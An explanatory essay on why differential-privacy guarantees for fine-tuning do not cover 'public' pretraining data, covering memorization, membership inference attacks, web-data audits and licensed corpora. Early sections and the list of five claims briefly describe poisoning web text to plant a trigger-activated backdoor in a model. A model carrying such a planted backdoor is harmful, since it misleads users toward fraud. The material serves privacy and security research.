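# The hidden trust assumption in splitting training data into public and private

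## How the split between public and private data works

Developers of AI models often divide their training data into two parts and protect only one. The larger part, usually text or images that anyone can download from the web, counts as public, and the developer trains on it without restriction. The smaller part, such as medical records or customers' messages, counts as private, and the developer trains on it with a method that limits what the finished model can reveal about it. Much recent work on training models with privacy guarantees relies on this division. Methods for removing data from trained models and for keeping dangerous knowledge out of them use similar divisions.

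A company that wants a language model to help its staff answer customers may have several years of customers' messages to train it on. The content of these messages is sensitive, but their grammar and general structure are not. The company can therefore take a model that learned those things from web text, and use its own messages only for the rest. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022), a critique of this whole approach, discusses a very similar case.

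### From web text to a company's model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset behind Google's Gemma 2 27B model holds 13 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Our company has no part in this stage and downloads the weights from whoever made them.

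Fine-tuning continues training from those weights on a smaller dataset for a particular use, here the customers' messages. Post-training is the broader term for all training after pretraining that turns a language model into an assistant or agent, including the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The model the company downloads may already be post-trained, but either way it trains on the web text first and the customers' messages last. Because fine-tuning only adjusts the existing weights, the effects of the web text can survive it.

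### What can go wrong with training data

Memorization means that a model has stored particular training examples, which a user can sometimes extract. A common test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. At the company, an employee who types the start of a customer's complaint might get the rest of it, including the account number.

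Membership inference is a more modest attack. The attacker already has a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. A correct "yes" can do harm by itself. If the company gives debt advice, it reveals that the author of the message was a client. Researchers often score these attacks by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

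Poisoning means planting content in the training data to change how the model behaves. The result may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour or mechanism that stays inactive until a particular input, called the trigger, activates it. For example, someone could plant web pages that lead the model to recommend a fraudulent payment site whenever a customer's message contains a certain phrase.

A customer may ask the company to delete her messages, but deleting them from the database doesn't change the model's weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data. The sure way is to train again without that data, which takes as much computation as a full training run. Researchers look for updates that take less computation, some of which come with a mathematical guarantee that the result is close to retraining. Several methods also set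 aside part of the training set as core data, on the assumption that nobody will ever need to remove it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is the usual formal answer to memorization and membership inference. The idea is that the result of training should be about as likely with any one record in the dataset as without it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

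Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. The number δ allows for a small probability of failure, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

If we ignore δ, including her message in the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. For example, if a model trained without her message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of correctly completing a customer's account number by luck, including it could raise that chance to at most about 1.1 in 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1. At ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the limit is about 30%. ε also limits how confidently an attacker can tell whether her message was in the data. An attacker who starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely can become at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% sure at ε = 1 and 99.97%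 sure at ε = 8.

These limits hold against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. Most real attackers know far less, which is one reason practitioners accept values of ε that look alarmingly high. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide from a team mostly at Google, calls values below ten reasonable and values below one strong. Tramèr and colleagues describe ε = 8 as a fairly weak guarantee, and the arithmetic above seems to support them.

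The guarantee also depends on what the company counts as one record. If each message is a record, a customer who wrote forty messages gets much less protection than the stated ε implies, because the ε that covers all her messages together grows roughly in proportion to their number. Counting all of a customer's messages as one record avoids this but makes training harder.

The standard way to train with DP is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Ordinary SGD takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which to move the weights to reduce the model's error), averages the gradients and moves the weights a little. One step of DP-SGD on the customers' messages goes like this:

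1. Draw a random batch, with each message having the same small chance of entering it. Call the expected batch size B.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each message in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length is greater than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise to the sum, and divide by B to get a noisy average.
5. Move the weights a little way against that average.

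In symbols, the noisy average is

g̃ = (1/B) · ( Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) )

where σ sets the amount of noise. After clipping, adding or removing one message can change the sum by at most C, and the noise is in proportion to C, so it can mask any single contribution. Each step spends some of the privacy budget. Accounting software works out the total over all steps and reports the final ε. After that, the company can copy, query or publish the model without spending more, because no computation on the output of a DP procedure can weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the private data.

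### Why the split is attractive

The noise hampers training because it can be much larger than the gradient. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured both in an image classifier during its first pass through the data, at ε = 4. With batches of 256 images, the average clipped gradient had a length of 0.33 and the noise a length of 5.71. With batches of 4,096, the gradient exceeded the noise, 1.76 to 1.01. Larger batches therefore help, but they need more computation, and DP-SGD is already slow. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, report that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as with ordinary SGD.

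A pretrained model has much less to learn through this noise than one that starts from random weights, which has to learn everything, including how English works. Pretraining also does not weaken the privacy guarantee for the messages, which holds for any starting weights that do not depend on those messages. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy," the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD, already describes pretraining a model on one set of small photographs, treated as public, before training it privately on another.

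The best-known illustration uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs that a model must sort into 1,000 kinds of object. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best private models without pretraining got about 39% of images right at ε = 8, while a private model pretrained on 4 billion web images got 86.8% right at the far stricter ε = 1. The best model trained on ImageNet alone without privacy reached at least 86.7%, so pretraining appeared to remove the accuracy loss from privacy. But part of the improvement came from the extra data itself, since 4 billion more images would also help a model trained without DP.

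These results all predate 2025. Without pretraining, little seems to have changed by November 2025, when *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reported 38.1% at ε = 8 and still listed 39.2% as the state of the art.

A more recent comparison comes from medicine, where data really does need to be private. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained the same network from five different starting points to recognize five findings in chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC in percent, averaged over five datasets. Random guessing would score 50.

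| Starting point | AUC at ε ≤ 1 | AUC without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 52.1 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 66.8 | 84.6 |
| 1.7 billion web images | 73.2 | 85.7 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Chest X-rays, pretraining with DP | 77.2 | 84.4 |

The choice of pretrained model hardly matters when the classifier is trained without differential privacy (DP), but it changes the score by 15 points under a strict privacy budget. Under that budget, a classifier with no pretraining is barely better than guessing. Pretraining on X-rays works best, but the X-rays are patients' records, so "public" describes them poorly. Pretraining on them with DP lowers the score by about five points and still beats pretraining on web images.

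The gain from public data depends a good deal on the task and the baseline. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) compared one network with and without ImageNet pretraining at ε = 1. Pretraining raised the AUC from 55.5 to 69.3 on photographs of the retina, but only from 76.9 to 78.5 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also used CheXpert, with a different network and training recipe, and their model without pretraining reached only 52.9. Some of the reported benefit of public data may therefore come from weak baselines.

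Public pretraining can help even when the private data look unlike the public data, so the similarity that concerned Tramèr and colleagues does not explain all of its benefit. In *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, Thaker, Setlur and colleagues (2024) chose tasks that are rare on the web, such as finding tumours in tissue images and classifying satellite photographs. On the tumour task and one of the two satellite tasks, their pretrained model did no better than chance before further training. Pretraining still improved private training by up to 67% over starting from scratch. Their explanation is that the public data reveal a small set of useful features, so private training only has to find the right combination of them. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, the error depends on the number of shared features, which is much smaller than the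 number of raw inputs, with an added term for mistakes in finding those features.

For language models, the clearest evidence comes from giving up the split and protecting the pretraining data as well. VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters (individual weights) that Google released in 2025, was trained with DP from the first step of pretraining, at ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training used 2,048 specialized chips and batches of about 518,000 sequences. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so the noise that DP adds does not explain the whole difference. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma roughly equal to non-private models from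 five years earlier. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses it as its example of private pretraining.

Our company could build on a model like that and accept the loss in quality. Or it could take an ordinary pretrained model, fine-tune it with DP-SGD, and truthfully tell its customers that their messages have a mathematical privacy guarantee. The second option is cheaper and gives a much better product.

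### Five claims in the word "public"

The company cannot offer any guarantee about the web text. DP fine-tuning limits the influence of each customer's message, but its guarantee does not cover what the model memorized in pretraining. Unlearning methods that rely on core data can remove a customer's messages but have no procedure for removing a web page from the core. A safety filter that screens the messages for dangerous material before fine-tuning does not affect what the model already learned from the web.

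If the company uses the downloaded model as it is and never trains on the messages, the accounting gives ε = 0, meaning perfect privacy, for those messages. This is true no matter how many strangers' phone numbers the model can output.

Mokhtari and colleagues define public data as data free of any privacy constraints. In practice the word has to carry more than that. A developer who treats a pretraining corpus as public, and wants the finished model to be private and safe, relies on five separate claims about it:

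1. **The data are not sensitive.** GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could complete the phone number of a man who had once included it in a submission to the government.
2. **The data are independent of the private data.** JFT, a Google image collection that researchers treated as public, contained parts of ImageNet, the set they were treating as private.
3. **Nobody has tampered with the data.** An attacker could edit a web page shortly before a developer copies it, and so plant a backdoor in the company's model.
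4. **Nobody will ever have to remove the data.** The creators of LAION-5B, a very large set of web images, took it down because it had unintentionally indexed child sexual abuse material.
5. **The data teach nothing dangerous.** Chemistry pages that are harmless one by one could together enable the company's support assistant to explain how to make a poison.

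## Whether publicly accessible data are free of sensitive information

When developers call web text public, they usually mean only that anyone can download it. But the word also tends to suggest that the people described in the text knowingly published it, that they agreed to its use for training AI models, and that a model can repeat it to strangers without harming anyone.

Text often has some of these properties without the others. A restaurant's phone number is harmless to repeat even if the owner has never thought about AI. A novelist who knowingly publishes a book may still object to training on it, even though it contains no secrets. A medical record on a badly secured server is accessible but has none of the other three properties. The claim that pretraining data are not sensitive depends on harmlessness, which no developer can check page by page across trillions of words. Accessibility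 is easy to check, so in practice developers use it as a proxy for the other three.

### Contextual integrity

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it, so using publicly accessible data can still violate privacy. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared (in confidence, for example). Each setting has its own norms about these, and changing any one of the five can violate them. A patient's test results may go to a doctor, but the patient would not expect them to reach an employer.

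Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, applied the theory to training text. One of their examples comes from the Enron corpus, a set of the collapsed energy company's emails that researchers often use. To arrange insurance, an employee had emailed their wife's Social Security number to a colleague. The exchange was ordinary, and the wife had written none of it, but once the emails became a public dataset, her number reached readers whom neither colleague had in mind.

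Much of the web has the same problem, because people post things for a particular audience. They also change their minds, and if someone deletes a post after a developer has copied it, a model trained on the copy can preserve it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers who want to promise privacy should train only on text that its writers explicitly meant for the general public, now and in the future. A user's private text could then be used to fine-tune a model that only that user can access.

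Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, object that research on language models tends to use only half of the theory. In Nissenbaum's version, the assessment begins with a broken norm. One then asks who gains and who loses from the new flow, how it affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. One may conclude that the norm should yield to the new flow. Eight of the nine studies they reviewed had reduced the theory to something narrower, such as a search for leaks of "private" data or a check of legal compliance.

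The neglected half of the theory matters for pretraining because a model can use the same page in two ways. A model trained on a man's letter to a government office can learn how people phrase such letters, and it can also memorize his phone number. He probably expected neither use, but the first does him little harm and improves the model for everyone, while the second benefits hardly anyone. Brown and colleagues' rule would exclude the whole letter unless he had meant it for everyone, which is safer but probably stricter than the full theory requires.

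### The argument against calling these models private

Tramèr and colleagues draw on this work but have a narrower target, the practice of advertising a model as private when DP covers only its fine-tuning. Kamath called the sensitivity of the supposedly public data their primary concern in AIhub's *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining* (2024), an interview about the paper after it won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

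1. DP fine-tuning gives no privacy at all to the people who appear in the pretraining data.
2. Web data contain sensitive information, which people either published for a narrow purpose or never meant to publish.
3. Large models memorize some of their pretraining data and can output it to anyone who uses them.
4. People who hear that a model preserves privacy will assume that this covers whatever it might reveal about them.
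5. The label therefore misleads people. Some of them will come to harm, and others may lose trust in DP even where an organization applies it to all of its data, as the US census does.

The first premise follows from the definition of DP. The third has direct support, since researchers have extracted people's phone numbers from GPT-2 and later from ChatGPT. Most of the dispute concerns the second and fourth.

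Tramèr and colleagues give several cases of sensitive information in publicly accessible data. The best documented is that of Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 learned from a government submission. The model can also supply his fax number, email address and street address. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with an extremely strict privacy budget of ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹². Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, the model completes it correctly, and he complains. The company replies that its privacy guarantee is intact because the number came from somewhere else. GPT-2 did memorize the number, and a real company could truthfully give the same reply.

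GPT-2's training data consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. One of these pages was a transcript of several thousand messages from an online chat in which the participants discussed sensitive political and social topics. Unlike Peter W., who published his number knowingly, they probably didn't know that anyone was recording them, and they certainly didn't expect a language model to train on the transcript.

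The third case involves Copilot, a coding assistant trained on code from the hosting site GitHub. A GitHub user reportedly uploaded the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet by accident. Copilot memorized the key, and another user was able to withdraw money from the wallet. This is the most serious harm of the three, but it has the weakest evidence. Tramèr and colleagues rely on one news story and say "reportedly" themselves. Anyone who found the original file could also have taken the money.

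Publicly accessible images can also be sensitive. Many surveillance cameras are so poorly secured that anyone can watch their live footage, although passersby expect only security staff to see it. A model trained on enough photographs could also help someone search for every picture of the same person and so link an anonymous account to a name, even if none of the photographs is secret.

The fourth premise is an empirical claim about what people expect. Tramèr and colleagues support it mainly with the story of Peter W., not a survey, but it seems plausible. Few people who read that a chatbot is "privacy-preserving" would ask which stage of its training the phrase refers to.

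### Two objections

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on sensitive information can be harmful even when the information is already online, because the model can spread it much further than the original page did. They therefore disagree with the view that whoever posted the information caused the leak and training merely copied it. They compare the harm to doxing, the malicious publication of someone's personal details. A person who gathers an address, a workplace and a photograph from obscure parts of the web and posts them together does harm, even if each was technically public before.

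This reply is stronger when the information was hard to find. Legal scholars use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when facts about them are scattered or buried. A number in an old government document has some of this protection, which a model removes by completing the number on request. A number that any search engine returns at once has almost none. The reply is also strong where the original page has disappeared but the model can still reproduce it. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the developer bears some moral responsibility, leaving legal liability aside, and the reply seems good enough to support that. The objection concerns who is to blame for a leak. Even if the original publisher deserves all of the blame, it is odd to advertise a model as private when it outputs Peter W.'s address.

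Another reply is that the technology works as described, and that people would not feel deceived if they better understood that differential privacy (DP) covered only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues answer that people already struggle to understand DP when it covers all the data. Dividing data into two tiers makes this harder, especially since people often do not know which of their data are online.

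This answer only partly works. A company could write "we protect your messages, but the model may repeat things it read on the web", and most customers would understand that. Such a label would remove most of the deception and much of the risk to trust in DP. Tramèr and colleagues present that risk as a possibility but do not measure it, and they ask researchers to disclose such concerns more clearly. But no label helps the people in the pretraining data. Peter W. may never have heard of the company before its model gives out his address, and he could not undo that disclosure even if he understood ε perfectly.

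### Personal information in a web dataset

A few cases cannot show how common sensitive information is. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for it systematically in DataComp CommonPool, a research dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The images come from web pages that Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, copied between 2014 and 2022. CommonPool contains only links, captions and technical details, so each user has to download the images from the links. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the dataset more than 2 million times.

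In April 2025 the auditors took a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million samples). They used software to extract text from the images, then searched it and the captions for keywords and for strings that looked like names or card numbers. The automatic search made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so for documents and sensitive traits they counted only what they had confirmed by eye. They found credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's. Another 142 samples gave someone's full name with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Some of these came from news articles whose subjects had presumably agreed only to an interview.

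The auditors estimated how many real people's résumés the full dataset contains. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing illegible and obviously fake documents left 805. The auditors then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news page matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city or graduation year, which left 168. Multiplying by a thousand to cover the full dataset gives an estimate of about 168,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. The real number is probably higher, because the method misses résumés without the right keywords and people without a public profile. Some applicants had listed a disability or their children's dates of birth.

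CommonPool's creators expected the dataset to contain personal information and warned about it in their documentation. Their download tool blurs faces by default. To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random samples. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and manual inspection confirmed that 854 of these showed real people. This implies that the whole dataset contains between 100 and 119 million images with faces that the tool fails to blur. Most of these faces are very small, so many would be hard to recognize. However, any user can switch the blurring off, and the dataset includes face coordinates that make it easy to cut the faces out.

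Blurring also doesn't remove names from captions, and the creators did not try to remove names or identity numbers from the text. Some photographs also contain information that viewers don't see. The auditors re-examined about 5,000 images with location data and found that 28.6% gave precise coordinates, and about 6% of those also contained a full name.

Better filters would catch more sensitive information, but Brown and colleagues doubt that any filter could catch it all. A program can easily find a Social Security number in the usual format. The number is harder to detect if someone writes that "the first 2 digits are two two", and a program may be unable to detect a divorce revealed by a question about who will get custody of the children.

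The audit strongly supports the premise that web data contain sensitive information. It does not measure how often models reveal that information, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on an image of a passport may not be able to reproduce it. However, CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, which developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Researchers have made such generators reproduce training images almost exactly.

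#### The legal exemption for public information

Privacy laws differ in whether they cover publicly accessible data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, wherever it came from. It has no general exemption for public data, only a narrow one for sensitive details, such as health information, that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The consumer privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt "publicly available" information, which includes government records, widely distributed media, and whatever people have lawfully made public about themselves.

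Hong and colleagues, who include legal scholars, argue that this does not exempt most of the web. Both laws require a reasonable basis for believing that the person made the information public, and anyone who copies billions of pages without checking who posted what has no such basis. California's exemption also excludes information that someone shared with a restricted audience. Oregon requires consent for any use of children's data, and Hong and colleagues take this to apply even when the data are online.

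Their argument is convincing for a leaked passport or a photograph that somebody else posted. It is weaker for news articles and open social media profiles, and they accept that parts of CommonPool could be exempt. They also urge state legislatures to rewrite the exemption to clearly exclude indiscriminate scraping, which suggests that the current wording is unclear.

#### Working passwords

Credentials are easier to audit than personal details, because one can test whether they work. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. The scanner looked for passwords and API keys (codes that let one program log in to another's service) and tried each one on the service it belonged to. It found 11,908 that still worked, spread over 2.76 million pages.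 Leon works for Truffle Security, which sells credential scanning and so has an interest in alarming results. But a successful login is hard to exaggerate, and the companies that issued the keys later revoked or replaced several thousand of them with Truffle's help.

The scan does not fully support the title. Leon examined Common Crawl, not the data that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on, which is not available. Many of the keys were in the underlying code of web pages, and developers often extract only the readable text before training, which would discard some of these keys. However, about 63% of the keys appeared on more than one page, and one appeared 57,029 times. This repetition is concerning because models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated often in their training data.

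### Consent and refusal

If people could say in advance whether their data may be used for training, developers would not have to guess what is sensitive. But Brown and colleagues think informed consent is mostly impossible, because even experts only partly understand what a model will memorize, and because one person often cannot consent alone. If Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie, removing everything Alice wrote still leaves the news in Bob's messages. Tramèr and colleagues add that requests for consent can be misleading. Users who agree to share data "to help improve this product" may expect the developer, but not other users, to see it.

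Opting out after the data have been collected also works badly. Hong and colleagues report that someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B asked to have them removed, and one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Even a successful request may not remove every copy. The auditors traced one military document containing a Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name, but CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would have made no difference.

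Many owners have nevertheless tried to refuse consent. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined 47.7 million English-language samples from CommonPool and found 1.22 million with a copyright notice in the caption, image or metadata, which implies about 122 million in the full dataset. They also inspected 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or between 9% and 13% allowing for sampling error. The 50 most common web domains supplied about 45% of the English samples. Of the samples from those domains, 60% came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping.

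Websites can also post a robots.txt file listing pages that crawlers should avoid. Many of these files single out AI companies. Where a file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, it barred GPTBot from the entire site for 93% of samples. General rules for all crawlers did so for only 4%. These requests have little effect on CommonPool, because its download tool does not identify itself as an AI crawler. Some sites also block Common Crawl, probably because their owners changed their minds after it had copied their pages.

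These figures are only a rough guide to what people want. A copyright notice asserts ownership and may have nothing to do with AI or privacy. Terms of service often come from a hosting company rather than the photographer. The signals rarely appeared on the same samples, so a developer who respects only one will miss most of the others. The absence of a signal is also weak evidence of what people want, since many do not know that anyone is collecting their data.

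### Openly licensed text

Developers could avoid some of these problems by pretraining on data they have permission to use. Tramèr and colleagues called for models built on curated data or data used with consent, but left open whether such models would perform well. In 2025 several groups tried a similar approach using openly licensed text, which the copyright holder allows anyone to use, change and share.

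*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents an 8-terabyte collection of such text and text in the public domain. Its 30 sources include scientific papers, government documents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. The researchers used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters each, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. The 1-trillion-token model beat earlier models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's Llama 1, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at coding and factual knowledge.

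Comma was weaker on PIQA, which tests practical common sense, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations and on which VaultGemma also did poorly. Performance on HellaSwag depends heavily on text such as personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sports, where people also write about themselves. The Common Pile has little of this text, and leaving it out may have directly caused some of the lost accuracy.

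The models that Comma matched date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better on most tests after training on 36 trillion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues point out that this is at least 18 times as much as Comma's training, so the comparison is weak evidence of the quality of their data. Openly licensed text is also in short supply, and they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. The supply is even smaller in other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, little more than 1% of what Google used for Gemma 2 27B.

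*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) isolates the effect of the data by training the same models on different datasets. Common Corpus, another licensed collection, gave the worst results at every scale. The dataset behind Comma did better but still fell short of carefully filtered datasets without licensing limits. A third permissively licensed set, MixtureVitae, nearly matched FineWeb-Edu, a popular selection of web pages, on the average of 11 tests. Almost all of its catching up came from two tests that favour models trained on instruction-like text. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. Licensed text therefore seems to reduce performance somewhat at present, although the differences among the three licensed sets suggest that selection and mixing matter at least as much as the licence. None of these tests involves fine-tuning with DP, which matters most to a company with private messages.

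An open licence would also not have solved Peter W.'s problem, because it comes from the copyright holder, who is often not the person the text describes. Kandpal and colleagues note that the holder may never have thought about AI training. Court decisions are in the public domain and name many people. The Common Pile includes public-domain logs of all discussions since 2004 on the chat channels of Ubuntu, a free operating system. These logs are the same kind of text as the transcript that ended up in GPT-2. Before training Comma, Kandpal and colleagues ran a program that replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. It would probably have replaced Peter W.'s phone number but not his street address.

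## What a privacy guarantee for fine-tuning covers

A guarantee for fine-tuning does not extend to the people whose details appear in the web text. The reason becomes clear if we write the whole process, from web text to finished model, as a single function. Call the web text D_pub and the customers' messages D_priv. Pretraining, P, turns the web text into starting weights. DP-SGD, here called F, turns those weights and the messages into the finished model:

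M(D_pub, D_priv) = F(P(D_pub), D_priv)

The definition of differential privacy (DP) compares two datasets that differ in one record. With two inputs, we also have to specify which of them may change. The theorem behind DP-SGD covers changes to the messages. For every D_pub that does not depend on the messages, every pair D_priv and D_priv′ that differ in one message, and every set S of possible finished models,

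Pr[M(D_pub, D_priv) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_pub, D_priv′) ∈ S] + δ

D_pub is the same on both sides of the privacy comparison. The proof only requires DP-SGD to clip each message's gradient and add noise in proportion to the clipping limit, which it does whatever the starting weights are. The guarantee for the messages therefore holds whatever web text the model was pretrained on, even if that text is sensitive.

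A guarantee for the web text would need a similar inequality in which D_pub changes and D_priv stays the same. No finite ε makes that inequality true in general. In the simplest case, a company freezes most of the network and trains only the last layer, as is common in private fine-tuning, so the frozen weights appear unchanged in the finished model. Suppose pretraining is deterministic and produces weights θ if the web text includes a certain page, and slightly different weights θ′ if it doesn't. Let S be the set of models whose frozen part is exactly θ. The probability of S is 1 with the page and 0 without it, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. This is false for every finite ε unless δ = 1, in which case any training method would satisfy it.

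Real pretraining is partly random, for example in the initial weights and the order of the data, and a company may also fine-tune all the weights with noise. Both make θ and θ′ harder to tell apart. But ordinary pretraining sets no privacy limit on how far one page can move the weights, and the noise in fine-tuning is only large enough to mask one message. A particular page may have little influence on the finished model, but no theorem guarantees this.

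### A phone number at ε = 0.1

Suppose, in a case like Peter W.'s, that a web page gives a woman's ten-digit phone number, and our company's chatbot, fine-tuned at ε = 0.1, still completes the number correctly 95% of the time.

This is consistent with the theorem, which compares two training runs that differ in one customer's message. Both runs include the woman's page in their web text. If we ignore δ, leaving out any one message can multiply the 5% chance of a wrong completion by at most e^0.1, to about 5.5%, so the chance of a correct completion would still be at least 94.4%. In practice, leaving out a message would probably make no difference.

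For the woman, the relevant comparison is between a model pretrained with her page and one pretrained without it. Including the page raises the model's chance of being right from about 1 in 10 billion, the odds of a random guess, to 95%. A DP guarantee would need an ε of about 23 to allow that increase, because e^23 is roughly 10 billion. The same chatbot therefore has ε = 0.1 for each customer's message and an effective ε of at least 23 for the woman's web page.

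*VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning can create a "false sense of security" for this reason. The risk is greater when a developer releases the weights, since attackers can then examine the model directly and query it as often as they like.

### Whether fine-tuning hides the pretraining data

The lack of a guarantee does not prove that information leaks. Fine-tuning changes a model and often gives it a different task. If a model was trained on animal photographs and then fine-tuned to sort X-rays, someone who can only query the fine-tuned model may learn little about the photographs.

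Abascal, Wu and colleagues, in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2024), tested this with a new membership inference attack. They describe the problem as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger pretrains a model on one dataset and fine-tunes it on another.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, they pick a random record from the pretraining data. On tails, they pick a record from the same source that was not in the pretraining data.
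3. The attacker receives the record and may query the fine-tuned model, but not the pretrained one.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in the pretraining data.

The attack relies on shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. For image classifiers, Abascal and colleagues pretrained 129 models, each on a random half of the same dataset, and fine-tuned each on a random part of a second dataset. They attacked one model using the other 128 as shadow models, then repeated this with different targets. About 64 of the shadow models had been pretrained on any given photograph and about 64 had not, so the attacker could compare how the two groups behaved.

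Attackers usually look at how confident a model is in a record's correct label, but a fine-tuned model may no longer have that label. For example, one pretraining photograph showed a dugong, a marine mammal, but the fine-tuned models had no dugong category. Models whose pretraining data included the photograph were still more confident than the others that it showed an elephant or a platypus, while their confidence in "scissors" was nearly the same.

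The attack therefore uses the confidence scores for all labels. The attacker queries each shadow model with eight flipped or cropped versions of the photograph, which gives 1,024 sets of scores, half of them from models trained on the photograph. The attacker then trains a small neural network, called a metaclassifier, to tell the two halves apart, and applies it to the target model's scores.

An average such as AUC can hide an attack's near-certain results for a few people. Abascal and colleagues therefore also report the true-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack finds, when it wrongly flags only 0.1% or 1% of non-members. Random guessing at those rates would find 0.1% or 1% of members, respectively. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of very small photographs, with 10 categories in the first and 100 in the second. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

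| Pretraining data and fine-tuning task | AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, then 101 kinds of object | 0.914 | 20.7% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100, then 20 broader categories | 0.777 | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned with DP at ε = 1 | 0.723 | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| The same, fine-tuned with DP at ε = 0.5 | 0.722 | 3.3% | 10.7% |
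| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 0.684 | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned with DP at ε = 0.5 | 0.662 | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, then breeds of cats and dogs | 0.552 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Wikipedia text, then encyclopedia topics | 0.673 | 3.4% | 8.8% |
| Wikipedia text, then topics of online questions | 0.593 | 2.6% | 4.2% |

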